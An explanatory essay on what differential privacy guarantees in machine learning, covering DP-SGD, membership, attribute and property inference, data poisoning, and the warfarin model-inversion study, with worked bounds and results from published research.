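# The limits of differential privacy as a security tool for machine learning

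## What differential privacy promises, and against whom

A computation on personal data has differential privacy (DP) if changing any one record would barely alter the probability of any result. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced the definition in 2006 for databases that answer statistical queries. According to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), organisations including large technology corporations and the US Census Bureau have since deployed it.

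A machine learning model can retain details of the examples it was trained on. Developers use differential privacy (DP) to limit what an outsider can learn about one training record from the finished model. Researchers have also proposed it as a defence against people who tamper with the training data. It is easy to claim more for DP than the mathematics supports. NIST gives the example of a software vendor who guarantees that nobody will be able to re-identify a person in a database. Its *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (March 2025), by Near, Darais and colleagues, is intended to help organisations assess such claims.

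### A count with noise

Suppose a hospital holds records on 1,000 patients and wants to publish how many of them have diabetes. The true number is 100. An outsider who already knows the diagnosis of 999 patients could work out the last one from the exact count. The hospital therefore adds random noise to the count, drawn from the Laplace distribution, which peaks at zero and falls away exponentially on both sides. The distribution's scale sets its width and equals the average size of the noise.

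If one patient who does not have diabetes is replaced with one who does, the true count rises from 100 to 101. The old and new datasets are neighbouring because they differ in one record. With a scale of 1, the hospital publishes a number above 102 with probability 6.8% if the true count is 100, and with probability 18.4% if it is 101. The second probability is 2.72 times the first, and no other set of results gives a larger ratio. With a scale of 10, the two probabilities are 40.9% and 45.2%, a ratio of only 1.11. An outsider then learns much less about the replaced patient, but the published count is off by 10 on average instead of 1.

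The general definition puts a limit on this ratio. A randomised algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The hospital's count satisfies this with δ = 0, and with ε = 1 for the smaller noise (e^1 is about 2.72) or ε = 0.1 for the larger. Smaller values of ε and δ mean a stronger guarantee, and practitioners call the two numbers the privacy budget. The sensitivity is the most that one record can change the result. To reach a chosen ε with Laplace noise, the hospital sets the noise scale to the sensitivity divided by ε. One patient can change a count by at most 1, so the scale is 1/ε.

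The term δ allows a small violation of the e^ε bound, which some useful kinds of noise need, including the Gaussian noise common in machine learning. *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023) repeats the usual advice to keep δ far below 1/n for a dataset of n records. In the worst case, an attacker can identify each record with probability δ, so with a million records and a δ of one in a million, the attacker would identify one record on average.

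There is less agreement on ε. Analysts who publish simple statistics typically choose a value below 1, according to Ponomareva and colleagues, while deep learning practitioners usually accept anything up to 10. At ε = 10, the factor e^ε is about 22,000, so the definition would permit a result with a 1 in 22,000 chance without a person's record to become nearly certain with it.

### Records, repeated releases and groups

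An ε has no clear meaning without a stated unit of privacy, which is what counts as one record. If the hospital stores each visit as a separate record, a guarantee for one record hides a single visit, and a patient with twenty visits gets much weaker protection. Developers can choose a single training example or everything one user contributed as the unit, and the choice is even harder for text. The meaning of ε also depends on how neighbouring datasets differ. Some definitions allow one record to be added or removed, and others allow one record to be replaced with another. Ponomareva and colleagues estimate that the replacement version is about twice as strong at the same ε, so two published values may not be comparable.

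Later processing cannot weaken the guarantee. The hospital may round its noisy count, and an attacker may combine it with other databases or run any program on it. As long as nobody goes back to the original records, the same ε and δ apply. This is because any conclusion an attacker computes from the output corresponds to the set of outputs that lead to it, and the definition's bound holds for "every set S".

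Each new release computed from the records weakens the privacy guarantee. If the hospital publishes ten noisy counts about the same patients, each with ε = 0.1, an attacker can combine them, and the ten releases together have a guarantee of ε = 1. This is called composition, and in its basic form the ε values add up, as do the δ values.

Group privacy is the weaker guarantee that DP implies for k records that change together. To derive it, change the records one at a time and apply the definition at each step. Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities of some result after zero, one and two changes. Then p₀ ≤ e^ε · p₁ + δ, and p₁ ≤ e^ε · p₂ + δ. Substituting gives p₀ ≤ e^(2ε) · p₂ + δ(1 + e^ε). After k changes, the inequality is the one that Oprea and Jagielski (2021), in *Does Differential Privacy Defeat Data Poisoning?*, use:

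Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^(kε) · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ(e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1).

The factor grows exponentially with k. For the hospital's count at ε = 0.1, ten patients together have the protection that one patient has at ε = 1, which is still useful. Ponomareva and colleagues consider a case in which each user contributes up to 20 examples and the guarantee for one example is ε = 2 with δ = 10⁻²⁴. For a whole user, ε becomes 40. The factor e^40 is about 2 × 10¹⁷, so the bound rules out almost nothing.

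DP also permits some inferences by design, because it limits only how much the results can depend on whether a person's record is included. Suppose a medical study establishes that smoking causes cancer. An insurer who knows that a customer smokes can then raise its estimate of that customer's risk. The customer may be worse off, but the study would have reached the same finding without their record, so DP permits the inference. No definition could forbid all such inferences and still allow useful research or let a model learn from its training data.

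### One step of private training

A neural network has many adjustable values, called parameters, which developers usually train by stochastic gradient descent. At each step, the algorithm takes a small batch of examples and computes a gradient, a list of numbers showing how the model's error on the batch would change if each parameter moved slightly. It then adjusts the parameters to reduce that error.

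The hospital can add noise to its finished count, but adding noise to the final parameters of a normally trained network fails, as Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016) explain in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*. Nobody has a useful bound on how far one example can shift those parameters, and noise large enough for the worst case would ruin the model. The paper's method, DP-SGD, adds the noise during training.

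1. Sample a batch. Each of the N training examples enters with probability L/N, so that the batch holds L examples on average.
2. Compute the gradient separately for each example, and clip it. If its length exceeds a set limit C, shrink it to length C. With C = 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to a fifth of its size, and a gradient of length 0.4 stays as it is.
3. Add the clipped gradients together.
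4. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum, where σ is a noise setting that the developer chooses. Divide the result by L.
5. Multiply by the learning rate, which sets the size of the step, and subtract the result from the parameters.

Clipping limits how much one example can change the sum of the gradients, just as one patient can change a count by at most one. A raw gradient can be arbitrarily long, so without clipping, no amount of noise would be enough to hide any one example's contribution. After each gradient is clipped to a length of at most C, adding or removing one example changes the sum by at most C. Training updates the parameters using only the noisy sums, so the guarantee for the sums also applies to the model.

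Training repeats this step thousands of times, and the privacy guarantee has to cover the composition of all the steps. Abadi and colleagues devised a tighter way of bounding the total privacy loss, the moments accountant, which uses the exact distribution of the noise and the random choice of each batch. In their example, with 10,000 steps, batches of 1% of the data, σ = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the best general composition theorem of the time gives ε of about 9.34, and the moments accountant gives about 1.26. The training run is the same in both cases, and the lower figure comes only from a better proof. This kind of accounting does not tighten the guarantee as much for groups of records, where the exponential growth remains.

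DP-SGD is still a standard method ten years later, and *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes the same sequence of clipping, noise and update. The survey *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) lists its well-known drawbacks: lower accuracy, heavy use of memory and computing power for the separate gradients, sensitivity to settings such as C and σ, and a tendency to amplify existing biases. Developers can also lose the guarantee without noticing. Ponomareva and colleagues warn that tokenizers (the components that split text into units), certain network layers and the search for good settings may use the private data outside the five steps, and that many academic papers don't account for this.

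### Threat models and kinds of attack

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can change. In *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019), the attacker knows the whole training set and the learning algorithm, but not the random noise that the algorithm will draw. The attacker can alter, add or delete at most k records, and wants the resulting model to behave in a chosen way, such as mislabeling certain inputs.

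Abadi and colleagues use a threat model for DP in which the attacker knows the training method, can inspect the parameters, and may even control every training record except the one being protected. However, the threat model covers only what leaks through the output. DP does not stop someone from breaking into the hospital's server and copying the records. Ponomareva and colleagues recommend access controls as the main protection for raw data and the intermediate stages of training, and see DP as most relevant to the final parameters and the model's predictions.

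NIST's (2025) taxonomy of attacks on machine learning sorts them by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Three of its privacy attacks matter here. The first is membership inference, in which the attacker tries to find out whether a given record was in the training data. This can be damaging even if the attacker already has the whole record. *Lower Bounds for Query Release* (Smith and Ullman, 2021) describes a study that enrols only patients with diabetes and records only their demographic details. An attacker who finds out that someone is in the study also learns that they have diabetes.

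In attribute inference, the attacker knows some facts about a person and uses the model to guess an unknown attribute. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) measures the success of such an attack by how much better it works on people in the training data than on the general population. This measure isolates the harm that comes from being in the training data. An attack that works equally well on everyone scores zero, though it may still harm the person whose attribute is guessed. In property inference, the attacker wants to learn a fact about the whole training set or the population it was drawn from, such as the share of patients with a disease.

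Other attackers want to change the model's behaviour. In data poisoning, they add or alter training data. Targeted poisoning aims to cause errors on a few chosen inputs. In its simplest form, the attacker adds many copies of one person's photograph under another person's name. A backdoor is a poisoned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. In an example from *Data Poisoning and Differential Privacy* (Amini, Li and Shu, 2018), the attacker adds a small pattern to the corner of 100 training images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digit images, and relabels them all as "0". The resulting classifier labels 90% of test images with the pattern as "0" and performs well on ordinary images. NIST notes that an attacker who plants a backdoor through the data must control both the training data and the inputs at the time of use. In test-time attacks, also called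 evasion, the attacker leaves the training data alone and makes small changes to an input so that the finished model misclassifies it.

### Why the definition bounds membership inference

Of these attacks, membership inference is the closest to the definition of DP. *Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies* (Humphries, Rafuse and colleagues, 2020) describes it as a game. A data owner tosses a coin to choose which of two records, z or z′, to add to a fixed set of records, then trains a model on the result. The attacker sees the model, both candidates and all the other records, and must decide whether z was in the training data.

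Any strategy for this game amounts to a set of models for which the attacker answers "yes". The true positive rate T is the probability that training with z produces a model in that set. The false positive rate F is the same probability for training with z′. The two datasets are neighbours, so the definition applies at once:

T ≤ e^ε · F + δ.

*That which we call private* (2019) uses the bound in this form. The definition also holds for the models on which the attacker answers "no", with the two datasets swapped, which gives 1 − F ≤ e^ε · (1 − T) + δ. Adding the two inequalities and rearranging yields the result of Humphries and colleagues:

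T − F ≤ (e^ε − 1 + 2δ)/(e^ε + 1).

The attacker's advantage is T − F, which is 0 for blind guessing and 1 for a perfect attack. Yeom and colleagues, who introduced this measure, had proved a limit of e^ε − 1, which is uninformative once ε passes 0.69 because it exceeds 1. At ε = 1, *That which we call private* lowers the limit to 0.63, and the formula above lowers it to 0.46. The table shows the limits the formulas give when δ is negligible and neighbouring datasets differ by the replacement of one record.

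| ε | Greatest possible advantage | Most often right, starting from even odds | Most members found at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 0.46 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 0.76 | 88% | 7.4% |
| 4 | 0.96 | 98% | 55% |
| 8 | 0.999 | 99.97% | no limit |

At ε = 1 or below, the guarantee provides real protection against any attacker, including one using methods nobody has invented yet. At ε = 8, which is well within the usual range for neural networks, the proof rules out very little. Earlier experiments, which Humphries and colleagues review, found that known attacks did poorly even against models with a large ε. These results are useful evidence about those attacks, but they don't guarantee protection against others.

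The bound on membership inference also limits attribute inference, if we measure it as Yeom and colleagues do, by how much better an attack does on training records than on the general population. They show how to turn any attack with this advantage into a membership attack.

All this assumes that the two training sets in the game differ only in the candidate record. In practice, the people in a training set often share something, such as a hospital or a region, that people outside it do not. Humphries and colleagues tested existing attacks on data of this kind. When they separated members from non-members with a clustering algorithm, some attacks identified members perfectly even though the training had used DP. The other members' records had revealed what the group had in common, and DP limits only what a person's own record adds.

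Whether this counts as a failure depends on what one expects of the model. Smith and Ullman point to a health study in Framingham, Massachusetts, which enrolled a large share of the town's residents. An attacker who guessed that a given resident took part would often be right without looking at any results, and it would be odd to blame the published statistics for that. Humphries and colleagues reply, in effect, that real attackers will use whatever patterns the data contain, so tests on independent records understate the danger. They stress that DP itself is not broken. Still, their experiments give anyone deciding whether to release a model a good reason not to read the table above as a limit on everything an attacker might learn about membership.

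### From privacy to poisoning

The definition of DP requires that changing one record cannot change the algorithm's behaviour by much, no matter who changes the record or why. It does not mention secrecy. Amini and colleagues conclude that a person who gave false information to a private database could not substantially change the probability of any event by lying.

Group privacy applies to data poisoning because a poisoned training set differs from a clean one only in the k records an attacker has changed. Suppose a learning algorithm with ε = 0.5 and δ = 0 has a 1% probability of producing a model that mislabels a certain image when trained on clean data. An attacker who replaces three records can raise that probability to at most 1% × e^1.5, or about 4.5%, however carefully they design the records. This bound holds even if the developer cannot find the poisoned records and does not know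 the attacker's goal.

Most defences against poisoning target particular attacks, so such a general guarantee was attractive. Private learning algorithms existed for many tasks, and each would already provide some resistance to poisoning. Ma and colleagues therefore proposed DP as a general defence, and proved a limit on what an attacker can achieve with k poisoned records.

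## Inferring a patient's genetic marker from a drug-dosing model

Warfarin prevents blood clots, but the right dose is hard to choose and can be ten times higher for one patient than for another. Too little leaves the patient at risk of a stroke, and too much can cause uncontrolled bleeding. Part of the variation is genetic, so researchers have built models that predict the dose from a patient's genes, medical history and demographic details. They often publish the models but keep the patient records private. In *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (2014), Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues studied what such a model reveals about patients' genes and whether differential privacy would help.

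### From a dose back to a gene

The International Warfarin Pharmacogenetics Consortium collected patient data from 21 sites in nine countries. The dataset is public, and Fredrikson and colleagues used it as a stand-in for similar private datasets. They trained a linear regression model on 2,644 patients and set aside another 853 for validation. The model predicts a patient's stable dose, which keeps their blood clotting at the desired rate. Its inputs include age, height, weight, race, other medicines and variants of two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9.

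The attacker wants to know which form of VKORC1 a patient has. Everyone carries two copies of the gene, and each copy is either A or G at the relevant position, so the possibilities are A/A, A/G and G/G. The attacker can run the model and also knows:

- the patient's stable dose of warfarin
- the patient's age, race, height and weight or, in a stronger version of the attack, everything in the record except the two genes
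- how common each value of each attribute is among patients, which studies often publish
- how large the model's errors usually are, which researchers often publish with the model.

The model works from genes to dose, and the attack runs it in the opposite direction. Fredrikson and colleagues call this model inversion.

1. List every possible complete record that matches what the attacker knows about the patient. The list includes records with each form of VKORC1.
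2. Run each record through the model to get a predicted dose.
3. Give each record a weight, which is higher if the predicted dose is close to the patient's real dose and if the values in the record are common among patients.
4. Add up the weights for each form of VKORC1, and guess the form with the highest total.

Suppose the model predicts 3 mg a day for a woman if she is A/A, 4.5 mg if she is A/G and 6 mg if she is G/G. If she takes 3 mg, the attacker will guess A/A unless that form is very rare.

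The attack identified the form of VKORC1 correctly for up to 58% of patients, compared with 36% for always guessing the most common form. Fredrikson and colleagues also trained a model to predict the form directly from the patient data, and it was only about five percentage points more accurate than the attack. For CYP2C9, neither method was more accurate than always guessing the most common form, which is right about 75% of the time, so attackers cannot always recover an attribute that a model uses.

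### The effect of DP on the attack and on patients

Fredrikson and colleagues then repeated the attack on models trained with two DP methods current in 2014. One adds Laplace noise to the function that linear regression minimises. The other publishes a noisy histogram of the patient data, from which anyone can generate artificial records and train a model. They tested values of ε from 0.25 to 100.

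With private regression at ε = 1, the attack on VKORC1 was only about five percentage points more accurate than guessing the most common form. At ε = 20, it worked nearly as well as it did without DP. The attack was more accurate against private histograms than against private regression at every ε, reaching up to about 63%. Two methods with the same ε can therefore give an attacker quite different chances of success.

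Fredrikson and colleagues simulated a clinical trial with the validation patients to find out how the noise would affect them. Each patient started on the standard fixed dose of 10 mg a day, a dose from the ordinary model, or a dose from a private model. The simulation followed their blood clotting for 90 days, including dose adjustments at clinic visits, and estimated the risk of stroke, bleeding and death. For ε of 5 or below, the private models raised the risk of death and other serious harm to as much as 1.26 times the fixed-dose risk. The fixed dose was therefore safer than these models, and also more private because it uses no genetic data. The private models reduced some of the risks only at ε = 20 and above, where they gave little protection against the attack.

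At small ε, the noise protected the genetic marker by making the model less accurate. The attack relies on the link between VKORC1 and the dose, which also makes the model useful to doctors. With only 2,644 patients, the noise needed for ε = 1 obscured that link. More patients would allow a more accurate model at the same ε, because the noise has to hide only one patient's data regardless of the dataset's size. An attacker could then invert that model. The protection in this experiment came largely from the small dataset, so a hospital with far more records should not expect it.

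### Patients who were never in the data

Fredrikson and colleagues also attacked the 853 validation patients, whose records were not used in training. The attack on VKORC1 was only three percentage points less accurate for them, so most of its success did not depend on the patient's record being in the training data. The attack would also work on someone who starts taking warfarin next year and has never shared any data.

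Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of DP, responded to attacks of this kind in a 2016 blog post, *Statistical inference considered harmful*. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) relates his argument that it may be impossible to prevent such a "breach" if the model reflects statistical facts about the population. If researchers discover that certain visible traits are closely linked to a genetic disease, anyone who knows this can infer something about a stranger's genome by looking at them. A model's developer cannot prevent such inferences by choosing different training data, because a useful model must predict well for people outside that data. McSherry has also distinguished between "your secrets" and "secrets about you", in words that pennmkse quoted on Twitter. DP protects what only your own record could reveal, but not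 what others can work out about you without it.

The defenders' best-known example is the link between smoking and cancer described earlier. *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues, 2021) uses it to defend the US Census Bureau's adoption of DP. Another group had predicted the ethnicity of about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina from their names and addresses. The predictions were as accurate with the Bureau's differentially private data as with the older data, so the group concluded that DP might not protect everyone's privacy. Bun and colleagues reply with the example of Mr S, a 40-year-old smoker. Scientists established the link before he was born, so his data cannot have contributed to it. Bun and colleagues argue that inferring his higher risk of cancer therefore doesn't violate his privacy, and that to conclude otherwise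 would define science as a privacy attack.

They also argue that the prediction concerns a relationship in the population and not the individual, because it changes if we enter "non-smoker" instead. This argument is less convincing for the warfarin model, because the attacker enters a particular patient's real dose and gets a better guess about that patient's genome.

Opponents focus on the person whose attribute the attacker guesses. *Inferential or Differential* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2012) uses the term inferential privacy for protection against conclusions drawn from other people's records, and points out that DP does not provide it. *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (Jayaraman and Evans, 2022) notes that the kind of inference that caused the harm makes no difference to the victim. If an insurer raises a patient's premium because of a guess about their genes, the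 patient pays the same whether or not their record was in the training data. Patients can avoid the risks of contributing data by refusing to take part, but they cannot opt out of inferences drawn from other people's records.

The smoking example is also unusually favourable to the defenders of DP, because the link between smoking and cancer is public knowledge. A company's model may contain a pattern that no outsider has seen, and publishing the model then lets attackers make inferences they could not make before.

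If we defined privacy by comparing what an attacker knows about a person before and after a release, every general discovery would count as a violation. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) also illustrates this problem with smoking. Both sides agree on what DP does and disagree mainly about what to call a privacy violation. A hospital that wants to publish a model has to consider the risk to patients who contribute their records and, separately, the risk to everyone the model can make predictions about. DP limits only the first of these risks. Where privacy and usefulness conflict directly, Fredrikson and colleagues suggest restricting access to the model.

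### Comparing members with non-members

Yeom and colleagues define an attack's advantage as its success rate on people in the training set minus its success rate on the general population. When the attack infers VKORC1 from the ordinary warfarin model, this advantage is about 0.03. With private regression at ε = 1 or below, Fredrikson and colleagues found no difference in the attack's success rate between the two groups. By this measure, DP worked as promised, although there was little leakage to remove.

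Francis and Wagner (2024), in *Towards more accurate and useful data anonymity vulnerability measures*, conclude that the warfarin attack should not count as a vulnerability. They want researchers to compare every attack with the best guesses that the same data allow about people who are not in it. For example, someone who always guesses that a computer scientist is male might be right 80% of the time without breaching anyone's anonymity.

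Francis and Wagner are right about most of the attack's success, but they dismiss the remaining three-point difference too quickly. Fredrikson and colleagues found that the difference persisted across 100 different splits of the data, so the model did leak something specific to the training patients. A small average difference can also hide a large effect on a few people. Francis and Wagner describe a case of this in the US census. The Census Bureau's original attack on its older data, given perfect information for matching people to records, inferred race and ethnicity with 75% precision, the same as guessing the majority group in each census block. But the Bureau's later attack was 95% precise for about 3.3 million people who were each the only person of their sex and age group in their block.

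### Does the model tell an attacker anything new?

Jayaraman and Evans instead measured how much an attacker gains from having the model. They compared attribute inference with imputation, the routine statistical practice of filling in a missing value from patterns in other records. If an attacker with a sample of similar records can guess just as well without the model, publishing it adds no risk.

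Jayaraman and Evans used records of 925,128 Texas hospital patients and 1,676,013 people from US census data. They trained a small neural network on 50,000 records from each dataset, to predict a patient's surgical procedure from the hospital data and whether a person earned more than $90,000 a year from the census data. The attacker then tried to infer another attribute, such as ethnicity. For the imputation attack, they trained a separate network on records outside the training set.

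Earlier attacks did poorly in this comparison. In the Texas data, always guessing "not Hispanic" was right for 72% of patients, as was imputation. Yeom and colleagues' attack, which tries each possible value and checks whether the completed record looks like a training record, was right for 58%. A new version that combined the model's confidence with imputation was right for 74%.

Average accuracy is a poor measure of the danger to minorities, so Jayaraman and Evans also set the attacker a harder task. The attacker had to pick, from 10,000 people in the training set, the 100 most likely to be Hispanic (in the Texas data) or Asian (in the census data). They gave the attacker 50, 500 or 5,000 records from the same population that were not used to train the model.

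Attackers who could only send inputs to the model and see its predictions rarely did better than imputation. Jayaraman and Evans therefore designed an attack for someone who has the model's parameters. It finds the ten internal units whose activity is most closely associated with the attribute, then ranks people by those units' activity. They ran it on ordinary models and on models trained with DP at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵. The table shows how many of the 100 choices were correct, averaged over five runs.

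| Target group | Records the attacker holds | Imputation, no model | Ordinary model's internals | Private model's internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic patients, Texas (28% of records) | 5,000 | 62 | 49 | 49 |
| | 500 | 39 | 52 | 48 |
| | 50 | 24 | 47 | 46 |
| Asian people, census (6% of records) | 5,000 | 91 | 85 | 88 |
| | 500 | 25 | 82 | 85 |
| | 50 | 55 | 67 | 76 |

An attacker with few records can learn a lot from the model, because it encodes patterns from 50,000 people, but an attacker with 5,000 records does not need it. The exact size of the gain in the census data is uncertain, since imputation did worse there with 500 records than with 50.

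DP made almost no difference to the attacks. The private census model predicted income as accurately as the ordinary one, at 86%, and the attack on it was at least as successful. This fits the explanation above for the warfarin results, since with 50,000 records the noise for ε = 1 left the population's patterns intact. In the Texas data, DP reduced the model's accuracy at its own task from 46% to 30%, yet the attack still worked, so even noise that makes a model less useful may not protect the attribute.

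The two ways of measuring the attack give very different results for the same private Texas model. With 5,000 records, the attacker made 49 correct choices among people in the training set and 48 among people outside it, an advantage of 0.01 by Yeom and colleagues' definition. But an attacker with only 50 records made 22 more correct choices with the model than without it. A developer who reported only the 0.01 would be right about what DP guarantees but could mislead people who want to know whether the model makes their ethnicity easier to guess.

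Jayaraman and Evans also tested whether people could protect themselves by withdrawing their records. In the Texas data, they found about 39 Hispanic patients per run whom the attack on the ordinary model identified but imputation would have missed. They deleted these patients' records and retrained the model. About 23 of the 39 were still exposed, and about 11 patients who had been safe became exposed. The remaining options are to limit access to the model or to find technical ways to make it reveal less about the population.

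### Poisoning that exposes other people's records

In the attacks above, the attacker does not alter the training data. In *Truth Serum*, Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues (2022) studied attackers who poison it to learn about other people's records. One method is to add several copies of the target's record with a wrong label. If the real record is also in the training data, it contradicts the copies and becomes an outlier, which tends to have an unusually strong influence on the model and is therefore easier to detect. In their experiments, poisoning less than 0.1% of the training data made inference attacks 10 to 100 times more effective. Poisoning helped with membership inference, attribute inference and the extraction of training data.

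DP covers this threat because the extra leakage comes from the target's own record. Its guarantee holds for every pair of neighbouring datasets, including poisoned ones, so the attacker cannot weaken the earlier bound on membership inference by choosing the other records.

Only the proven bound carries over to an attacker who can contribute records. Tests in which known attacks do poorly on clean data are weak evidence of how such an attacker would perform.

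### A limit on guessing an attribute

A bound on membership inference does not directly tell a patient how likely an attacker is to guess their genotype. Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, provide a formula for this. Their attacker knows the training algorithm and every record except the target's, which also covers an attacker who has poisoned the data. The formula is

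succ ≤ 1 − f(base).

Here, succ is the probability that the attacker guesses the attribute correctly after seeing the model, and base is the highest probability of a correct guess without seeing it. The function f describes how well the algorithm resists membership inference. Any attack with false positive rate α must miss at least a fraction f(α) of the members, so it can find at most a fraction 1 − f(α).

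A limit on membership inference also limits attribute inference, because an attribute attack can serve as a membership test that answers "yes" when the guess is correct. The test's false positive rate is the probability of a correct guess when the target's record was not used in training, which is at most base. Its true positive rate is succ, the probability of a correct guess when the record was used. So succ can be no higher than the true positive rate of the most powerful membership attack with a false positive rate of at most base.

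If we know only ε and δ, then

f(α) = max{0, 1 − δ − e^ε · α, e^(−ε) · (1 − δ − α)}.

Suppose an attacker knows a patient's dose and demographic details, along with the records of all the other patients. Without the model, the attacker could guess VKORC1 correctly 63% of the time, roughly the accuracy of Fredrikson and colleagues' direct predictor. With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, the largest of the three terms is e^(−1) × 0.37, or about 0.136, so the attacker's success rate with the model is at most 86%. The limit is 67% at ε = 0.1 and above 99% at ε = 5.

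The formula does not limit the 63% itself, because the baseline already includes everything the attacker can infer from population patterns. The same applies when someone guesses a personal attribute from what a user types into a language model.

A single pair of ε and δ describes an algorithm's privacy only crudely. Kulynych and colleagues get tighter limits by calculating f from the noise the algorithm adds. The state-level data from the 2020 US Census have a guarantee of ε = 10.6 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. Under a standard analysis, an attacker's success could rise by more than 99 percentage points over the baseline. An earlier refinement lowers this limit to 73 points, and their method lowers it to 52 in the worst case, for example from 24% to 76%. That is still a large increase, but the lower limit shows that a large ε can overstate the danger.

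Developers can use the tighter limit to add less noise. In a test with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, Kulynych and colleagues limited the increase in an attacker's success to 15 points. At that limit, the model classified the sentiment of short texts with 70% accuracy using their calculation and 52% using the earlier method.

They warn that developers could make a release look safer by choosing a baseline that is too low. In the warfarin example, a hospital might use 36%, the success rate of someone who always guesses the most common form of VKORC1. At ε = 1 the formula would then give a limit of 76% instead of 86%, because the hospital would have ignored what the attacker can infer from the patient's dose.

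## Inferring facts about a whole training set

Some attackers want to learn about an organisation rather than a person. A hospital may not want outsiders to learn its mortality rate or what share of its patients have HIV, and a company may not want competitors to learn that most of its customers have low incomes. Attackers use property inference, also called distribution inference, to learn such facts from a model. The attack can succeed even if it reveals nothing about any one patient or customer.

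### A game with two possible training sets

Suri and Evans (2021), in *Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks*, describe property inference as a game, much like the one for membership inference. One of their examples is a spam filter that a company trains on its own emails. Suppose half of the emails normally have a negative tone. If the share rises to 80% near the end of a financial quarter, the company may be doing worse than investors expect.

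1. The trainer tosses a coin to choose between two distributions of emails, one with 50% negative emails and one with 80%.
2. The trainer samples a training set from the chosen distribution and trains a model on it.
3. The attacker examines the model and says which distribution the trainer used.

The attacker knows both candidate shares and has other emails of the same general kind, but never sees the training set. The attacker's advantage has the same scale as in the membership game. *Distribution inference risks* (Hartmann, Meynent and colleagues, 2022) extended the game to attackers who estimate the share itself. If all shares from 0 to 100% are equally likely, the best blind guess is 50%, which is off by 25 points on average. The advantage is how much the attacker improves on that error.

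A classifier that only outputs labels can still reveal the share of women in its training data, and Hartmann and colleagues identify three reasons. First, the relationship between inputs and labels may differ between the two populations the data might have come from, and an accurate model will reproduce that relationship. Second, the model may be too simple for the data, so that it fits best where most of the records lie, as a straight line fitted to a curve does. Third, every training set is finite, so a model tends to learn less about groups with few records.

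Attackers usually look for these traces with shadow models. They train their own models on data from each candidate distribution, then check which group the target model resembles more.

### Why DP gives no useful bound

In the membership game, the two possible training sets differ in one record, but here they differ in a large fraction of the records. Suppose a hospital trains a model on 10,000 patients, and an attacker wants to know whether 40% or 60% of them are women. Turning one training set into the other means replacing 2,000 records, so group privacy multiplies ε by 2,000. Even at ε = 0.1, which is very strong for machine learning, the guarantee allows an output to be e^200, or about 7 × 10^86, times as likely under one training set as under the other. Since no probability can exceed 1, this bound places no practical limit on what the attacker can infer.

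A better proof would not solve the problem. Suppose the hospital publishes the number of women, with Laplace noise for ε = 0.1. The noise has an average size of 10, and the true number is either 4,000 or 6,000. An outsider who picks the closer number would be wrong only if the noise exceeded 1,000, which has a probability of about 2 × 10^−44. The release keeps the promised protection for every patient but still reveals which number is true. To reduce the group factor for 2,000 records to e, the hospital would need ε = 0.0005. The noise would then have an average size of 2,000, the same as the difference between the two possible numbers.

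DP is meant to allow inferences about a whole training set. Suri and Evans point out that most private algorithms aim to give the most accurate aggregate statistics they can while protecting individuals. A model of diabetes risk would be a poor one if it concealed how common diabetes is. Anyone designing a defence therefore has to decide first which facts are confidential.

### Private training in practice

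DP gives no useful bound here, but its noise might still hinder an attacker. *Dissecting Distribution Inference* (Suri, Lu and colleagues, 2022) tested this on a small neural network that predicts income from census data. The attacker had to distinguish training sets with 50% women from sets with some other share, between 0 and 100%. To do this, the attacker trained 50 shadow models on data from each candidate distribution, sent the same inputs to all of them and to the target, and chose the candidate whose models' predictions were most similar to the target's.

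| Target model | Accuracy at predicting income | Attack with ordinary shadow models | Attack with shadow models trained privately |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DP | 77.9% | 82.5% | – |
| ε = 1 | 77.0% | 69.3% | 86.4% |
| ε = 0.12 | 75.6% | 73.4% | 91.5% |

The apparent benefit of DP in the third column disappeared when the attacker trained the shadow models with DP-SGD and the same ε. Much of that benefit had come from the mismatch between the private target model and the ordinary shadow models. Organisations often publish their ε, so an attacker can easily copy it. The attack became more accurate than it was without DP, though the results come from a single dataset and varied widely with the share of women.

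Suri and colleagues also tried other kinds of noise. Flipping 40% of the census labels reduced the attack's average accuracy to 70%, but the attack still worked well when the training set had very few or very many women. With photographs of celebrities, they tried adversarial training, which trains a model to withstand small changes to its inputs. Moderate amounts made the attack more accurate, while a large amount nearly stopped it but reduced the model's accuracy at detecting smiles from 92% to 76%. In general, models that were better at their task leaked more about their training sets.

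### Doubts about the practical risk

The researchers who developed these attacks have also questioned them. Suri and Evans repeated an earlier attack that had distinguished training sets with 38% women from sets with 65% women in 97% of cases. In the original experiment, the attacker's data overlapped with the target's, and the two kinds of training set could differ in size and label mix. After Suri and Evans removed these differences, accuracy fell to 62%, so the original attack had apparently detected something other than the share of women.

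They also proposed a way to measure leakage: how many records would an attacker have to draw at random from the training distribution to guess equally well? For shares α₀ and α₁ and an attack with accuracy ω, their formula is

n = log(4ω(1 − ω)) / log(max{min(α₀, α₁)/max(α₀, α₁), (1 − max(α₀, α₁))/(1 − min(α₀, α₁))}).

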